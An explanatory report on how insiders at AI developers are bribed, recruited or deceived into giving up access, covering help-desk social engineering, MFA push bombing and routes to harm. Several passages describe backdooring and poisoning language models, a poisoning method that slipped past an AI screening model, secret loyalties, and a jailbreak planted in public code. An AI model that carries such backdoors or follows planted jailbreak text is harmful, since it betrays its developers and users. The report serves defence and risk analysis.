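# Insider compromise at AI developers: how people are brought to give up critical access, and what prevents it

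## What an insider is, and what a compromised one could do at an AI developer

An insider is a person with authorised access to an organisation's systems, premises or information. Insiders include employees, contractors and the staff of outside vendors. Insider compromise happens when someone outside the organisation gains use of that access, whether the insider sells it, gives it away by mistake or surrenders it under threat. Banks, armies and power companies have long faced this problem. It has become a concern at companies that build advanced AI because a fairly small number of people there can reach things that would be valuable, and possibly dangerous, if others obtained them. The most important of these are the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without its developer.

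The usual definitions come from two US government bodies. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Protect Your Organization...from the Inside Out* (2016), a guide for organisations of any size, defines the insider threat as the risk that a person with authorised access will use that access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm the organisation. The task force's older definition, from 2012, includes the same phrase but concerns harm to the security of the United States. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues quote it in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) and argue that AI models with privileged access now fall under it too. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), also covers people whose access has ended. It counts anyone who "has or had" authorised access or knowledge, so a researcher who left last month and remembers how the company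 stores its models is still an insider.

"Unwittingly" matters because an insider can do harm without being disloyal. For example, a help-desk worker may mean the company no harm but still let an intruder in by resetting a password for a convincing stranger.

### Five cases

CISA sorts insider threats mainly by intention, from careless to malicious, with additional categories for insiders who collude with outsiders and for third parties such as contractors. For understanding how outsiders get access, it is more useful to sort insiders' acts by whose idea they were and what the insider knew at the time, which gives five cases.

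A self-directed insider acts on their own initiative, whether for money, out of conviction or for revenge. No outsider has approached them, so this is not strictly insider compromise, but the damage can look the same and many of the same controls apply.

A recruited insider knowingly acts for someone else. In June 2011 a repair crew from American Superconductor, a Massachusetts firm that wrote control software for wind turbines, found a turbine in China running an unreleased version of the firm's own code. The firm's largest customer, Sinovel, had enticed a trusted employee in Austria to steal it. American Superconductor had kept the code on a separate server that few people could access, but the employee was one of them. According to the National Insider Threat Task Force, Sinovel promised him a job and $1.7 million, and he received $20,000. The firm's value fell from over $1 billion at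 the start of 2011 to about $87 million in late 2015.

A deceived insider believes the request is legitimate. The false story behind the request is called a pretext, and AI tools can make it more convincing. CISA revised its guide to insider threats in September 2026 and, according to Infosecurity Magazine, added material on AI used to manipulate or deceive.

A coerced insider knows the request is wrong but complies out of fear. CISA's list has no category for coerced insiders. The closest is the malicious insider, which fits poorly because CISA gives the motive as personal gain or harm to the organisation.

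Other insiders are hired under false identities. Hackread's *Verizon DBIR*, a summary of the telecoms company Verizon's 2026 survey of data breaches, describes a North Korean campaign that used around 15,000 stolen identities to pass interviews and win remote technical and marketing jobs. Local accomplices ran "laptop farms", collections of company computers that the workers operated from elsewhere. The aim was to send wages home to the state, but the jobs also gave the workers access to company systems.

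It is hard to establish how often malicious insiders act with or for an outsider. Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017) counts 157 insiders (14.0% of its collection) whom outsiders had recruited or induced, and 238 (21.3%) who colluded with at least one outsider. The difference suggests that some insiders made the approach themselves, or that nobody could tell who did. These counts leave out people whom an outsider tricked, since they were not malicious, and thefts that nobody noticed. The National Insider Threat Task Force cites an estimate that close to 75 percent of insider thefts go unreported or undetected. If that is roughly right, all such percentages are based on a minority of cases.

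### Access codes and the people who hold them

The outsider usually wants an access code from these people, meaning anything that opens a protected system. The most familiar kind is a password. A one-time code is a short-lived number that proves the person logging in has a particular phone or device. After a login, the server gives the user's browser a session token, and a thief who copies it can often carry on as that user without learning the password. Cryptographic keys are long secret numbers that people and programs use to unlock encrypted files, connect to servers or sign software as genuine. The power to approve an action also counts, although it is not a secret, because a manager who can approve a request for wider access can open a protected system to an attacker.

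At an AI developer, people in many different roles hold critical access. Researchers and engineers who train models work directly with the training systems, the data and the weights. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on hidden tampering with AI systems, points out that junior researchers and engineers attract less notice than executives. Executives can often override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need. Infrastructure administrators run the computing clusters and login systems, so they can grant access to themselves or others. Help-desk staff may never touch a model, but they can get into other people's accounts by resetting a password or moving a colleague's login to a new phone. Vendors who label data, test models or supply software also have accounts, which they sometimes use on computers the developer does not control.

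Multi-factor authentication (MFA), the standard defense against stolen passwords, requires a second proof of identity, very often a prompt on the user's phone. CISA's *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022) describes a login in which the user types a username and password, the login system sends a notification to an app on the user's phone, and the user presses "approve". Anyone who has the password can trigger the prompt, so an attacker can send hundreds of them in a short time, until the user presses "approve" by accident, out of irritation, or in the belief that one of the requests is real. Security staff call this push bombing, or MFA fatigue.

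In September 2022, an attacker got into an Uber contractor's account. According to Uber's *Security update* (2022), the attacker had probably bought the contractor's password on a criminal market after malware infected the contractor's personal device. The attacker then tried repeatedly to log in, which sent the contractor requests to approve the login. These requests kept the attacker out at first, but the contractor eventually accepted one.

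Number matching closes most of this gap. The login screen shows a number that the user has to type into the phone, and a user who receives an attacker's request cannot see the number on the attacker's screen. A caller posing as technical support could still read the number out to the user. CISA treats number matching as a stopgap for organisations that cannot yet adopt phishing-resistant methods, such as a hardware key that works only with the genuine website. It also advises security teams to investigate prompts that a user has refused, since a prompt normally appears only after someone has entered the right password.

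Even a hardware key protects an account only as well as the procedure for replacing the key, so an attacker can take over an account without the employee making any mistake. Scattered Spider is a criminal group that targets large companies and their contracted help desks. A joint advisory from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), the FBI and other agencies describes how its members posed as employees and persuaded support staff to reset passwords and move the second login factor to a device the group controlled.

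### From access to catastrophe

Several more things would have to go wrong before a stolen login at an AI developer led to a catastrophe, meaning mass casualties or the crippling of systems on which a whole country depends. There is less evidence about the later steps.

Copying the weights is the most discussed route. The thief has to reach the weights in a usable form, move a very large file out of the company before anyone stops the transfer, and find enough specialised chips and skilled people to run the model. The thief also has to undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. They then need a plan for an attack in which the model provides something they couldn't otherwise get, and the attack has to get past the victims' defences.

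Theft of AI secrets by insiders is well documented. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, cites the conviction of a former Google engineer who stole thousands of pages on chip designs and training software. It also warns that one compromised insider could take years of research "in minutes". That is plausible for code and documents but less clearly true of model weights, because a monitoring system could detect such a large transfer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, by insiders or anyone else, as of December 2025, though such a record would not include thefts that went undetected or that companies kept quiet.

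The middle steps are less doubtful, since users of openly released models already run them on their own hardware and remove their safety training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares stolen weights to such models, except that closed models are on average more capable and a thief has no reputation or legal standing to protect. Among other things, a thief would gain a model skilled at hacking. Pistillo and colleagues cite press reports that the US National Security Agency uses limited-release models mainly to scan systems for exploitable weaknesses. Someone with the weights of such a model could run the same kind of scan, and no company could cut off their access. It remains conjecture that a stolen model would then make the difference between a failed attack and a catastrophic one.

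An insider could change what a model does by tampering with its training. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. The simplest dangerous form of subversion is a backdoor, where a trigger, perhaps a certain phrase, sets off hidden behaviour such as writing insecure code. A model with a secret loyalty would pursue the attacker's interests without needing a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne judge that backdoors are already feasible and that secret loyalties are beyond current models, though perhaps not for long.

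Outsiders can attempt some of this by planting text on the public web, but they cannot control whether a developer collects it or whether it survives the developer's filters. An insider can read the filters first, and can also access the mostly private data used in post-training, the later stage in which developers shape a model's behaviour. In a fictional scenario by Banerjee and Aarne, set in 2028, Chinese operatives phish the login details of several engineers at an AI company and use them to learn how its filters work. They then plant poisoned data in public code repositories. The company takes nine months to discover that its coding agent has been adding security flaws to American software.

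That scenario requires an attacker with access to the data or the filters, and poisoned examples that the filters miss. The planted behaviour must survive the rest of training and all the testing. Customers must then install the model where failure would do serious harm, and the damage must spread before anyone traces it. Experiments suggest the early steps are possible. Banerjee and Aarne cite work by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters (individual weights). They also describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model assigned to screen the data missed the poisoned samples even after the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. Outside the laboratory, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public repositories that later let users get round the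 safety limits of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) cites a news report, which gives little detail, that an intern sabotaged model training by altering code.

AI is also widely deployed. In a survey that Banerjee and Aarne quote, 64% of US federal employees used it daily or several times a week. But nobody has shown that a planted behaviour can pass a frontier developer's tests and then do damage on a national scale. The 250-document result comes from models far smaller than the leading ones, and the claim that it holds at any size is an extrapolation. Some tampering is also fairly easy to catch. Crude edits to the weights stand out when compared with the copies that developers save during training, and a checksum, a short digital fingerprint of the file, would reveal that someone had swapped in a different model.

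Switching off monitoring or safety limits does no harm by itself, but it removes an obstacle for someone else. The insider needs an account with authority over the settings, and the change has to go unnoticed or unchallenged. A person or a model must then be ready to do what the limit would have prevented, and must finish before the limit is restored. Insiders and intruders have taken similar first steps at other organisations. Pistillo and colleagues cite Terry Childs, San Francisco's principal network engineer, who denied the city administrative control over parts of its own network. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners report that Scattered Spider, once inside a company, often read staff messages for signs that it had been discovered and joined the calls on which the security team planned its response. The later steps, in which disabling a safeguard at an AI developer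 leads to mass harm, are conjecture.

Secret use of an unreleased model requires the least from the attacker, who needs only a working login and the model's location and doesn't have to move a large file out of the company. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) treats such models as increasing the harm a malicious insider can do, but notes that their weights are probably no easier to steal than those of a public model. To cause a catastrophe, the user must go unnoticed in the usage logs, get harmful help despite whatever limits the internal version has, and carry out the plan before the developer cuts off access. The developer's ability to cut off access is the main difference from weight theft, since stolen weights can't be recalled.

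Part of this has reportedly happened. In April 2026, members of a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had opened only to selected testers, with the help of a contractor's credentials, according to a Bloomberg story summarised by SiliconANGLE (2026). Anthropic said that it was investigating and had no indication of activity beyond the vendor's systems. The account relies on one unnamed person, though Bloomberg also saw screenshots and a live demonstration. By that account, the group had used the model continuously since the day of release, but not for cyberattacks. Fortune (2026) repeats the claim that the group still had access when Bloomberg's story appeared.

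## How insiders are recruited with money, grievance or loyalty

Most research on how insiders come to work knowingly for an outsider concerns espionage, because governments have both recruited spies and prosecuted them. Criminal gangs now also try to recruit company staff, usually with much less preparation.

### The stages of a recruitment

The CIA teaches its officers a six-step recruitment cycle. *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment* (Burkett, 2013), published in the agency's journal, lists the steps as spotting, assessing, developing, recruiting, and handling the agent (the person recruited), and finally either passing the agent to another officer or ending contact. An employer sees less of this process. Someone approaches a member of staff, asks for something small, pays for it, and then asks for more.

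Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, describes a case that went through nearly every step. Tai Shen Kuo, a Louisiana businessman, collected information for a contact in the Chinese government. He met his first source, James Fondren, at their country club. Fondren had just retired from the Air Force and was struggling to start a consulting business. Kuo's second source, Gregg Bergersen, was a Pentagon weapons analyst who hoped to leave government for a well-paid consulting job. Both men had access, or could regain it, and both wanted something Kuo could appear to offer. Employers can see very little of this stage. At most, staff might mention a new acquaintance who is unusually curious about who works on what.

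Kuo presented his requests to each man as business. He asked Fondren to write opinion papers for a friend in Hong Kong, supposedly an academic. He told Bergersen that he was setting up a defence consulting firm in Taiwan and would need partners. Bergersen believed that his information was going to Taiwan, a deception that intelligence officers call a false flag. By now there were more signs that others could notice. Fondren's business had only one client, who took him on a trip to China. Kuo paid for Bergersen's trips to Las Vegas and his gambling there. Rules on declaring outside work, gifts and foreign travel give an employer a chance to ask about such things, if people declare them.

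The first request is usually for something that hardly seems secret. Burkett's example is an internal telephone directory. Kuo asked Bergersen for publicly available reports and plans from his office, then for restricted documents, then for classified ones. By the end Bergersen understood what he was doing. The FBI secretly filmed him in a rental car telling Kuo that he would go to jail if anyone found out. He then waited in the car while Kuo copied out parts of a classified report in a restaurant. A colleague could notice someone collecting documents that their work does not require.

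Payments can be small. Fondren received between $800 and $1,500 for each of about 30 papers over eleven years, or at most about $45,000 in total. Larger sums tend to show in a person's spending, but this protects an employer only if someone asks where the money came from. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, earned less than $70,000 a year but paid more than $500,000 in cash for a house and drove a $40,000 Jaguar to work. According to Burkett, this spending helped to expose him, but by the time he was arrested in 1994, he had been spying for nine years.

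Dependence comes last. A recruiter can blackmail an insider who has taken money, because the insider has a crime to hide, but a skilled recruiter may not need to. Ames walked into the Soviet embassy in 1985 intending to make a single sale for $50,000. Victor Cherkashin, the embassy's head of counterintelligence, paid him and then said that the KGB's only concern was his safety. To protect him, it had to know which of its own people might tell the CIA about him. Ames wrote down the names of almost every CIA source in the Soviet Union. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow on and off for 15 years, became attached to his handlers. When they failed to answer a signal, he wrote that it had been "a long and lonely time". Colleagues may see the strain of such a double life without knowing its cause. Burkett writes that many agents burn out or start making mistakes.

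Many spies skip the early stages of recruitment. Of the Americans in Herbig's collection who began spying after 1989, 59% volunteered, most often by contacting a foreign embassy. Friends or relatives recruited about four in ten of the others. Training staff to be wary of strangers would miss both groups.

### Two accounts of motive

Intelligence officers have long summed up the reasons for spying as MICE, which stands for money, ideology, coercion (or compromise) and ego. A recruiter can exploit any of these. Burkett thinks the list is too crude. Ames needed $50,000, but that doesn't explain why he then gave away far more than he had come to sell. Pyotr Popov, a Soviet officer who sold secrets to the Americans in the 1950s, wanted to support a wife and a mistress, but Burkett adds that Popov's American case officer also reminded him of an older brother who had opposed the Soviet regime. Treating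 such an agent as hired help can backfire. Burkett quotes an earlier writer on espionage who had seen officers cut off an agent's pay to enforce discipline and get unreliable information as a result.

Burkett proposes six principles of influence from the psychologist Robert Cialdini as a replacement. People tend to return favours, defer to authority, want what is scarce, act consistently with what they have already done, say yes to people they like, and follow what others do. Consistency explains the request for the telephone directory. Someone who has agreed to "share data" once starts to see themselves as a person who shares data, so the next request seems less of a change. Burkett finds the same pattern in the Korean War, when Chinese interrogators got American prisoners to write that life in the United States was imperfect. The interrogators then had them expand on and defend the statement,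 until some confessed on film to war crimes they had not committed.

The evidence for this account is stronger for everyday life than for espionage. Cialdini describes a Boy Scout who offered him a five-dollar circus ticket and then, before he had answered, a one-dollar chocolate bar. He bought two bars, though he says he doesn't like chocolate. Field experiments confirmed that people agree to a small request more readily after someone has made a larger one. Risking prison is a different sort of decision, and Burkett applies the same principles to it by rereading old spy cases. With hindsight, it is easy to find liking or an exchange of favours in almost any long relationship. Still, his account fits the slow recruitments well. If ordinary social habits can draw people in, employers who look only for greedy or unhappy staff will miss some of those at risk. Burkett recommends the principles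 to recruiters because they would let officers recruit beyond the people with obvious weaknesses.

In *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, published in the same journal in 2015, Shaw and Sellers start from the employer's perspective and come close to the opposite view. They write, "Normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts." Their critical-path model has four elements, which build up roughly in order.

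Personal predispositions come first, such as illness or addiction that affects judgment, trouble getting on with others, a history of breaking rules, and ties to people with hostile or competing interests. Next come personal, professional or financial stressors. Thomas Dolce, an Army civilian convicted of espionage, said he did most of his spying in the three years when his wife was dying of cancer, not long after his mother's sudden death. Concerning behaviours at work follow, such as quarrels, security violations or unreported foreign travel. The last element is a poor response by the organisation, which may ignore the signs or handle them in a way that makes matters worse. Before Chelsea Manning passed a huge number of classified files to WikiLeaks in 2010, the Army had taken away Manning's weapon after a violent episode and planned a discharge, but left Manning's access to classified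 systems in place.

A clumsy response to misconduct can also do harm. Shaw and Sellers describe a company that fired its chief information officer for spying on its executives' messages. Several years later he hacked the company, and after he was caught he said he had done it because security staff had treated him rudely and humiliated him.

Shaw and Sellers cite an unpublished 2010 analysis by Rhiannon Weaver in which 78% of insiders had at least one bad experience at work before they contacted a foreign government, and 92% had one before they handed over protected information. In another study they cite, 20 of 24 convicted American spies had problems with alcohol, and nine drank more while spying. In attacks on financial companies' systems, someone else knew of the insider's plans or activities in 31% of cases, and that person was most often a coworker. This last figure may be the most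 useful to an employer, because knowing about a plan is much more specific than noticing that a colleague is unhappy.

Most of the other figures are seriously limited because they describe only people who offended. Weaver counted poor performance reviews, stressful workplaces and personal conflicts as bad experiences at work, and most people who have held a job for a few years have had one of those. Without a comparison group of similar employees who did nothing wrong, an employer can learn very little from the 92% figure about which unhappy employee is dangerous. Shaw and Sellers accept that only a small minority of people with the predispositions go on to act, and say that the field's ability to predict who will is "not well established". They also group spies and saboteurs with a mass shooter, though a man who opens fire on his colleagues may have little in common with one who sells a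 password. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, notes that practitioners and researchers have developed and reviewed the model for some 20 years. Practitioners evidently find it useful, but that is weaker support than a successful prediction.

The two accounts may partly describe different people. Shaw and Sellers explain how someone becomes angry or desperate enough to act, often without any prompting, while Burkett explains how a patient outsider gradually draws in someone who would never have started alone. An employer that adopts only the critical-path model will probably handle grievances better than attempts to recruit employees through friendship.

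### What the American spy cases show

The largest of these studies comes from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), which the US Defense Department set up in 1986 after the arrest of the Navy spy John Walker and his ring. Herbig's 2017 report covers 209 Americans who spied or tried to spy between 1947 and 2015. She divides them by when they began: 68 before 1980, 74 in the 1980s and 67 from 1990 on. Most had been convicted, but she also includes people who were not convicted if the evidence against them was clear, such as those who defected or died before trial.

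Researchers used a detailed codebook to classify each person's motives from press reports, court papers and books. When a person had several motives, they marked one as primary, which Herbig calls a subjective judgment. For some people, the only evidence was what they said after their arrest, when they had strong reasons to see themselves favorably.

In her summary, money makes up 28% of all the motives coded for the most recent group. Many people had more than one motive, so the share of people who had money as a motive was higher. The shares below are her counts divided by the number of people, so they add up to more than 100%.

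| Motive, of any strength | Began 1947–1979 (68 people) | Began 1980–1989 (74 people) | Began 1990–2015 (67 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 41 (60%) | 58 (78%) | 37 (55%) |
| Divided loyalties | 17 (25%) | 18 (24%) | 30 (45%) |
| Disgruntlement | 17 (25%) | 22 (30%) | 20 (30%) |
| Ingratiation | 6 (9%) | 12 (16%) | 22 (33%) |
| Recognition or ego | 2 (3%) | 7 (9%) | 18 (27%) |
| Thrills | 10 (15%) | 10 (14%) | 5 (7%) |
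| Coercion | 7 (10%) | 2 (3%) | 2 (3%) |

Money was still the most common motive after 1990, but by a smaller margin. When the coders had to choose one main motive, they chose money for 37% of the latest group and divided loyalties, meaning a commitment to another country or cause, for nearly as many. Ana Montes, a US defence intelligence analyst, spied for Cuba for more than 16 years without pay, so a check on her bank account would not have exposed her. She told the court that she felt "morally obligated" to help the island. Ingratiation, the wish to please a lover, friend or handler, rose from 9% to 33%. That supports Burkett's emphasis on relationships, although Herbig's coders were not testing his theory.

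Grievance has been a motive in a fairly steady quarter to a third of cases, often alongside another motive. An engineer who resented the terms of his early retirement from Lockheed in 1989 kept a cache of documents on Navy stealth and anti-submarine programmes, and later tried to sell it for $100,000 to buyers who turned out to be the FBI. A former employee who holds a grievance and has kept documents can therefore still be a risk after their access ends.

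Some of the change over time reflects who was counted. Almost everyone in the earlier groups had committed classic espionage, meaning that they gave, or tried to give, protected national security information to a foreign government. In the latest group 22% had not, and the group includes people who leaked to the press, broke export controls or stole trade secrets. Herbig gives this broader definition as one reason for the rise in divided loyalties. The groups are also small enough that a few unusual cases can change the percentages.

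Coercion played a part for only 11 of the 209 people, about 5%, and was the main motive for five, all of whom began before 1980. Herbig attributes the decline to the collapse of the Soviet bloc, whose services could no longer threaten relatives behind the Iron Curtain, and to homosexuality becoming much less useful for blackmail. Recruiters' preferences probably matter too. Burkett says that CIA training discourages coercion because coerced agents are angry and do only enough to avoid punishment. That drawback matters much less to a criminal who needs a single password, so the 5% figure may not apply to the theft of access codes.

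All these figures describe spies who came to public notice. Herbig says there are undoubtedly others who haven't been caught or whose cases remain secret. It is hard to tell which way this biases the figures. Lavish spending attracts attention, so paid spies may be easier to catch than unpaid spies who act out of belief. Someone who gave in to coercion once and kept quiet might never appear in the data, while a spy on trial has a reason to invent coercion. The study is strong evidence that recruited insiders have a wide range of motives, but much weaker evidence of how common each motive is.

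### Offers from criminal gangs

Espionage services can spend years recruiting one person, while a gang that wants to plant ransomware may make its offer in the first conversation. Ransomware is software that locks or steals a company's data so that the gang can demand payment.

In August 2020 a Russian man travelled repeatedly from California to Nevada to recruit a company's employee to put malware on its network, so that his group could copy the company's data and demand a ransom. Prosecutors alleged that he offered the employee $1 million, according to the Justice Department's arrest announcement, *Russian National Arrested for Conspiracy to Introduce Malware*. After meeting him, the employee told the company, which promptly called the FBI. The Russian man pleaded guilty in March 2021, and the Justice Department said that the swift response had stopped the scheme before any major theft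 of data.

In July 2025, Joe Tidy, the BBC's cyber correspondent, received an offer over the encrypted messaging app Signal from "Syn", who claimed to belong to the ransomware gang Medusa. NDTV's *Criminals Offer Reporter 'Life-Changing' Money To Hack BBC* reports that the gang offered Tidy a share of any ransom in return for access to his laptop. The share rose from 15% to 25%, which would be worth at least 2.5 million if the ransom reached the tens of millions that Syn expected, according to Dataconomy (2025). Syn called himself a "reach out manager" and offered an advance "trust payment" of 0.5 bitcoin, about $55,000, according to HaystackID, an electronic evidence company. He also said that the gang had made successful deals with insiders before, and MyJoyOnline, which republished Tidy's own account, adds that he promised to delete the chat afterwards.

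Syn applied Burkett's principles in quick succession. The job title suggested an established organisation, the claimed earlier deals suggested that other people had said yes, and the advance was meant to create trust. Nobody has confirmed that the earlier deals took place or that Syn spoke for Medusa.

Tidy pretended to be interested to learn how the plan would work. Then his phone began to fill with login prompts, the same push bombing that had worked on the Uber contractor. TechRadar describes how this made an online negotiation invasive and unsettling. The gang could now succeed if he approved a single prompt by mistake, even if he never agreed to the bribe. Staff who report a bribe offer may therefore need their accounts protected at the same time.

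The security company CrowdStrike found an insider who had apparently agreed to help hackers. *CrowdStrike denies breach after insider sent internal screenshots to hackers* (Paganini, 2025) quotes a November 2025 statement in which the company said it had dismissed him the previous month, after an internal investigation found that he had shared pictures of his computer screen. CrowdStrike said that its systems were never compromised. A criminal group called Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters had posted the screenshots on the messaging service Telegram.

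The price is known only from the hackers. Expert Insights' *CrowdStrike Fires Insider After Screenshots Sold To Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters* reports that members of the group claim to have paid $25,000 for the screenshots and for single sign-on cookies, which are session tokens that can open several company systems at once. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports instead that they had agreed to pay that sum for access to CrowdStrike's network. CrowdStrike did not specify whether the insider was an employee, a contractor or a partner. The hackers reportedly tried to pass the screenshots off as proof of a break-in through another company's software, which would have led a victim that believed them to search its suppliers' systems and leave the insider in place.

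### What the bribes were worth, and who reported them

The sums vary widely and have little to do with the harm the access could cause. Sinovel actually paid its recruit $20,000 for code whose theft helped ruin American Superconductor. Herbig describes a former engineer at an Air Force laboratory who sold two thumb drives to an undercover agent for $5,000. The drives held data that could have let a buyer seriously disrupt or destroy the military's satellite system.

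Ames's first payment was more than eight months' salary, and his estimated total of $2.7 million was nearly 40 years' salary. But only four people in Herbig's collection made a million dollars from spying. None of them began after 1989, and 68% of those who did received nothing. Across the whole collection, about half of the unpaid spies were caught before they could deliver anything. In the criminal cases, the promised sums are often far larger than the confirmed payments. A gang that offers a share of a future ransom pays nothing unless the attack succeeds, and the insider has no way to enforce the deal.

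High pay is therefore only a partial defence for an AI developer. A well-paid researcher might turn down $25,000, but an attacker who needs a password reset can offer the same sum to a contracted help desk worker, for whom it could be most of a year's income. The developer also can't outbid a buyer who values stolen model weights in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Good pay may still reduce the financial stress and resentment that Shaw and Sellers describe, but these cases don't test that directly.

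There is more to learn from the approaches themselves than from the kind of person who reports them. The Nevada employee and Tidy both faced plainly criminal requests. The employee was asked to install malware, and Tidy was asked to help a gang break into his employer's network. Neither could easily mistake the request for consulting work or a favour to a friend. Tidy also covered cybercrime for a living, so he was a strange choice of target and a poor guide to how other staff would react. The Nevada employee had someone to tell, and the company acted on the report straight away, but the Justice Department's announcements do not explain why the employee came forward.

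Such cases don't show how often people report bribe offers, because an offer usually becomes public when the target reports it or when someone catches the insider. An employee who deletes the message leaves no record. The cases do suggest that reporting is easiest early on, because someone who has already handed over a telephone directory, or spent a weekend in Las Vegas at a recruiter's expense, has to confess to that before they can report the recruiter.

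## How staff and employers are deceived into granting access

Outsiders can also trick people who would refuse any bribe into granting access. An honest employee usually gives up a code because the request resembles ones they handle every week and seems to come from someone entitled to make it, such as a manager or the IT department. The employee also has some reason to hurry, and checking would take time or imply that a senior colleague might be a fraud. Complying is usually the right decision, because nearly all such requests are genuine. Someone who verified every one would be slow at their job, and colleagues would complain.

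Deceived employees, unlike those offered a bribe, don't know that anything is wrong, so they have nothing to report and may learn what happened only when the damage appears.

### Help-desk resets

These pressures are especially strong at the help desk. Staff forget passwords and lose phones, and they can't work until someone restores their access. The help desk agent is there to fix the problem, often works for an outside contractor, and has probably never met the caller. Agents can expect a complaint if they turn away a real employee, but they may not hear for days that they helped an impostor.

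Clorox, the American maker of cleaning products, gave an unusually detailed account of such calls in its July 2025 lawsuit against the IT services company Cognizant over an attack by Scattered Spider in August 2023. Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025) reports that Clorox wants $380 million plus punitive damages. Cognizant had run Clorox's service desk since 2013. According to Today's General Counsel's *Clorox Sues Cognizant After Hack Exposes Lapses in Identity Verification*, Clorox says it required agents to check a caller's identity through an internal system and to notify the relevant people after every reset.

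Clorox alleges that a service desk agent gave a new password to a caller posing as an employee. According to the complaint, quoted by the security news site The Record, the agent then reset the employee's multi-factor authentication several times without checking the caller's identity, and never sent the emails that should have alerted the employee and their manager. The caller used the account to study the network and choose a second target, who worked in IT security. Two more calls to the service desk gave access to that account too.

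Cognizant denies blame. In a statement quoted by Carrier Management (2025), it said that Clorox had hired it for "a narrow scope of help desk services", which it had reasonably performed, and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity. The complaint gives only Clorox's side, and its three call transcripts are partial. But if the transcripts are accurate, the missing emails may matter as much as the missing identity check, because an email to the real employee can expose an attack even after an impostor has fooled the agent. Clorox also says that Cognizant repeatedly assured it that agents were following the procedure. A company can test such an assurance by having its own staff call the help desk posing as someone else.

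The April 2025 attack on the British retailer Marks & Spencer shows why asking the caller a few questions may not be enough. The company's chairman, Archie Norman, described it to MPs that July, in the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). The intruders got in on 17 April through "sophisticated impersonation", partly involving a third party, and the company discovered them two days later. Norman said they had presented themselves as a particular person, with that person's details, rather than simply turning up and asking for a new password.

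A security adviser at Huntress says more bluntly in Computer Weekly's *One year on from the M&S cyber attack* that the attackers phoned an outside service desk, pretended to be an employee and asked for a password reset. A commentary from King's College London says only that a contractor's support desk seems to have reset the password of an account with administrator rights. Norman had a reason to make the attack sound hard to stop, and security firms have a reason to make it sound preventable. Norman's account and the adviser's could both be true, since a caller who knows an employee's details can make a very simple request. Attackers can buy or look up birth dates, job titles and managers' names, so a help desk that relies on asking for these details can't tell an employee from a caller who has researched one.

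Norman estimated that the attack would cut profit by £300 million before insurance and other recoveries. The company later reported £131.3 million in incident costs and a seven-week suspension of online clothing orders, according to Retail Gazette's *Marks & Spencer expects return to profit growth after cyber attack hits* (2026). Logistics Matters' *M&S tallies cost of cyber attack at £131 million* (2026) reports that the company's insurers paid £100 million. Some of the disruption came from the company shutting down its own systems to contain the intruders. It had tripled its cybersecurity staff to 80 over the previous two or three years, but 50,000 people worked on its systems, and Norman pointed out that an attacker needed to get lucky with only one of them. An AI developer has fewer people to protect, but it can have the same weakness if a contractor handles its password resets.

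The attackers don't need to be experienced or well funded. British police arrested four people aged 17 to 20 over the attacks on Marks & Spencer and two other retailers (Krebs, 2025, *UK Arrests Four in 'Scattered Spider' Ransom Group*). In a separate case, American prosecutors allege that members of Scattered Spider carried out 120 intrusions between May 2022 and September 2025 and that victims paid at least $115 million in ransoms (Krebs, 2026, *Scattered Spider Hackers Plead Guilty on Day 1 of Trial*).

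### False colleagues

The caller in the Clorox case allegedly posed as an employee to deceive the help desk. Twitter's hackers did the reverse in July 2020, calling employees and posing as the help desk. New York's financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services (NYDFS), investigated because the victims included cryptocurrency firms. According to *NYDFS Issues Report on Twitter Hack*, a summary of the findings by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, the hackers called several employees on 14 July and said they were responding to a reported problem.

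The callers claimed there was a problem with the VPN, the software that staff used to reach the company's network from home. Many staff had recently switched to working from home, so this was easy to believe. The callers sent employees to a fake VPN login page, CyberScoop reports. Four employees gave up their login details, according to Orrick's *NYDFS urges regulating social media companies following hacks* (2020). The hackers used this access to post from well-known accounts, promising to double any bitcoin that people sent them, and stole more than $118,000.

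The alleged leader was 17. Linda Lacewell, the head of the regulator, called the attack unsophisticated, and her department also blamed gaps in Twitter's security leadership and its failure to prepare for the risks of remote work. The hackers stole a small sum, but they could post as public figures and financial firms, and could have used that access to try to move markets or spread false news.

The same pretext works by text message. Tyler Buchanan, a Scottish man, pleaded guilty in the United States over a scheme in which he and others sent hundreds of texts to employees of targeted companies. According to ITPro's *Brit pleads guilty amid Scattered Spider hacking spree claims*, the messages appeared to come from the employer or its IT supplier and linked to copies of the login page. The group hacked at least a dozen companies and stole more than $8 million in virtual currency from individuals.

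In January 2024, criminals defrauded the engineering firm Arup by deceiving an employee in its Hong Kong finance department who had the power to approve payments, so they did not need a password. He received a message that appeared to come from the chief financial officer in Britain and asked for help with a secret transaction. Fortune (2024) reports that he was suspicious at first but put his doubts aside after a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. According to the South China Morning Post, he made 15 transfers to five bank accounts over a week. The transfers came to about HK$200 million ($25.6 million).

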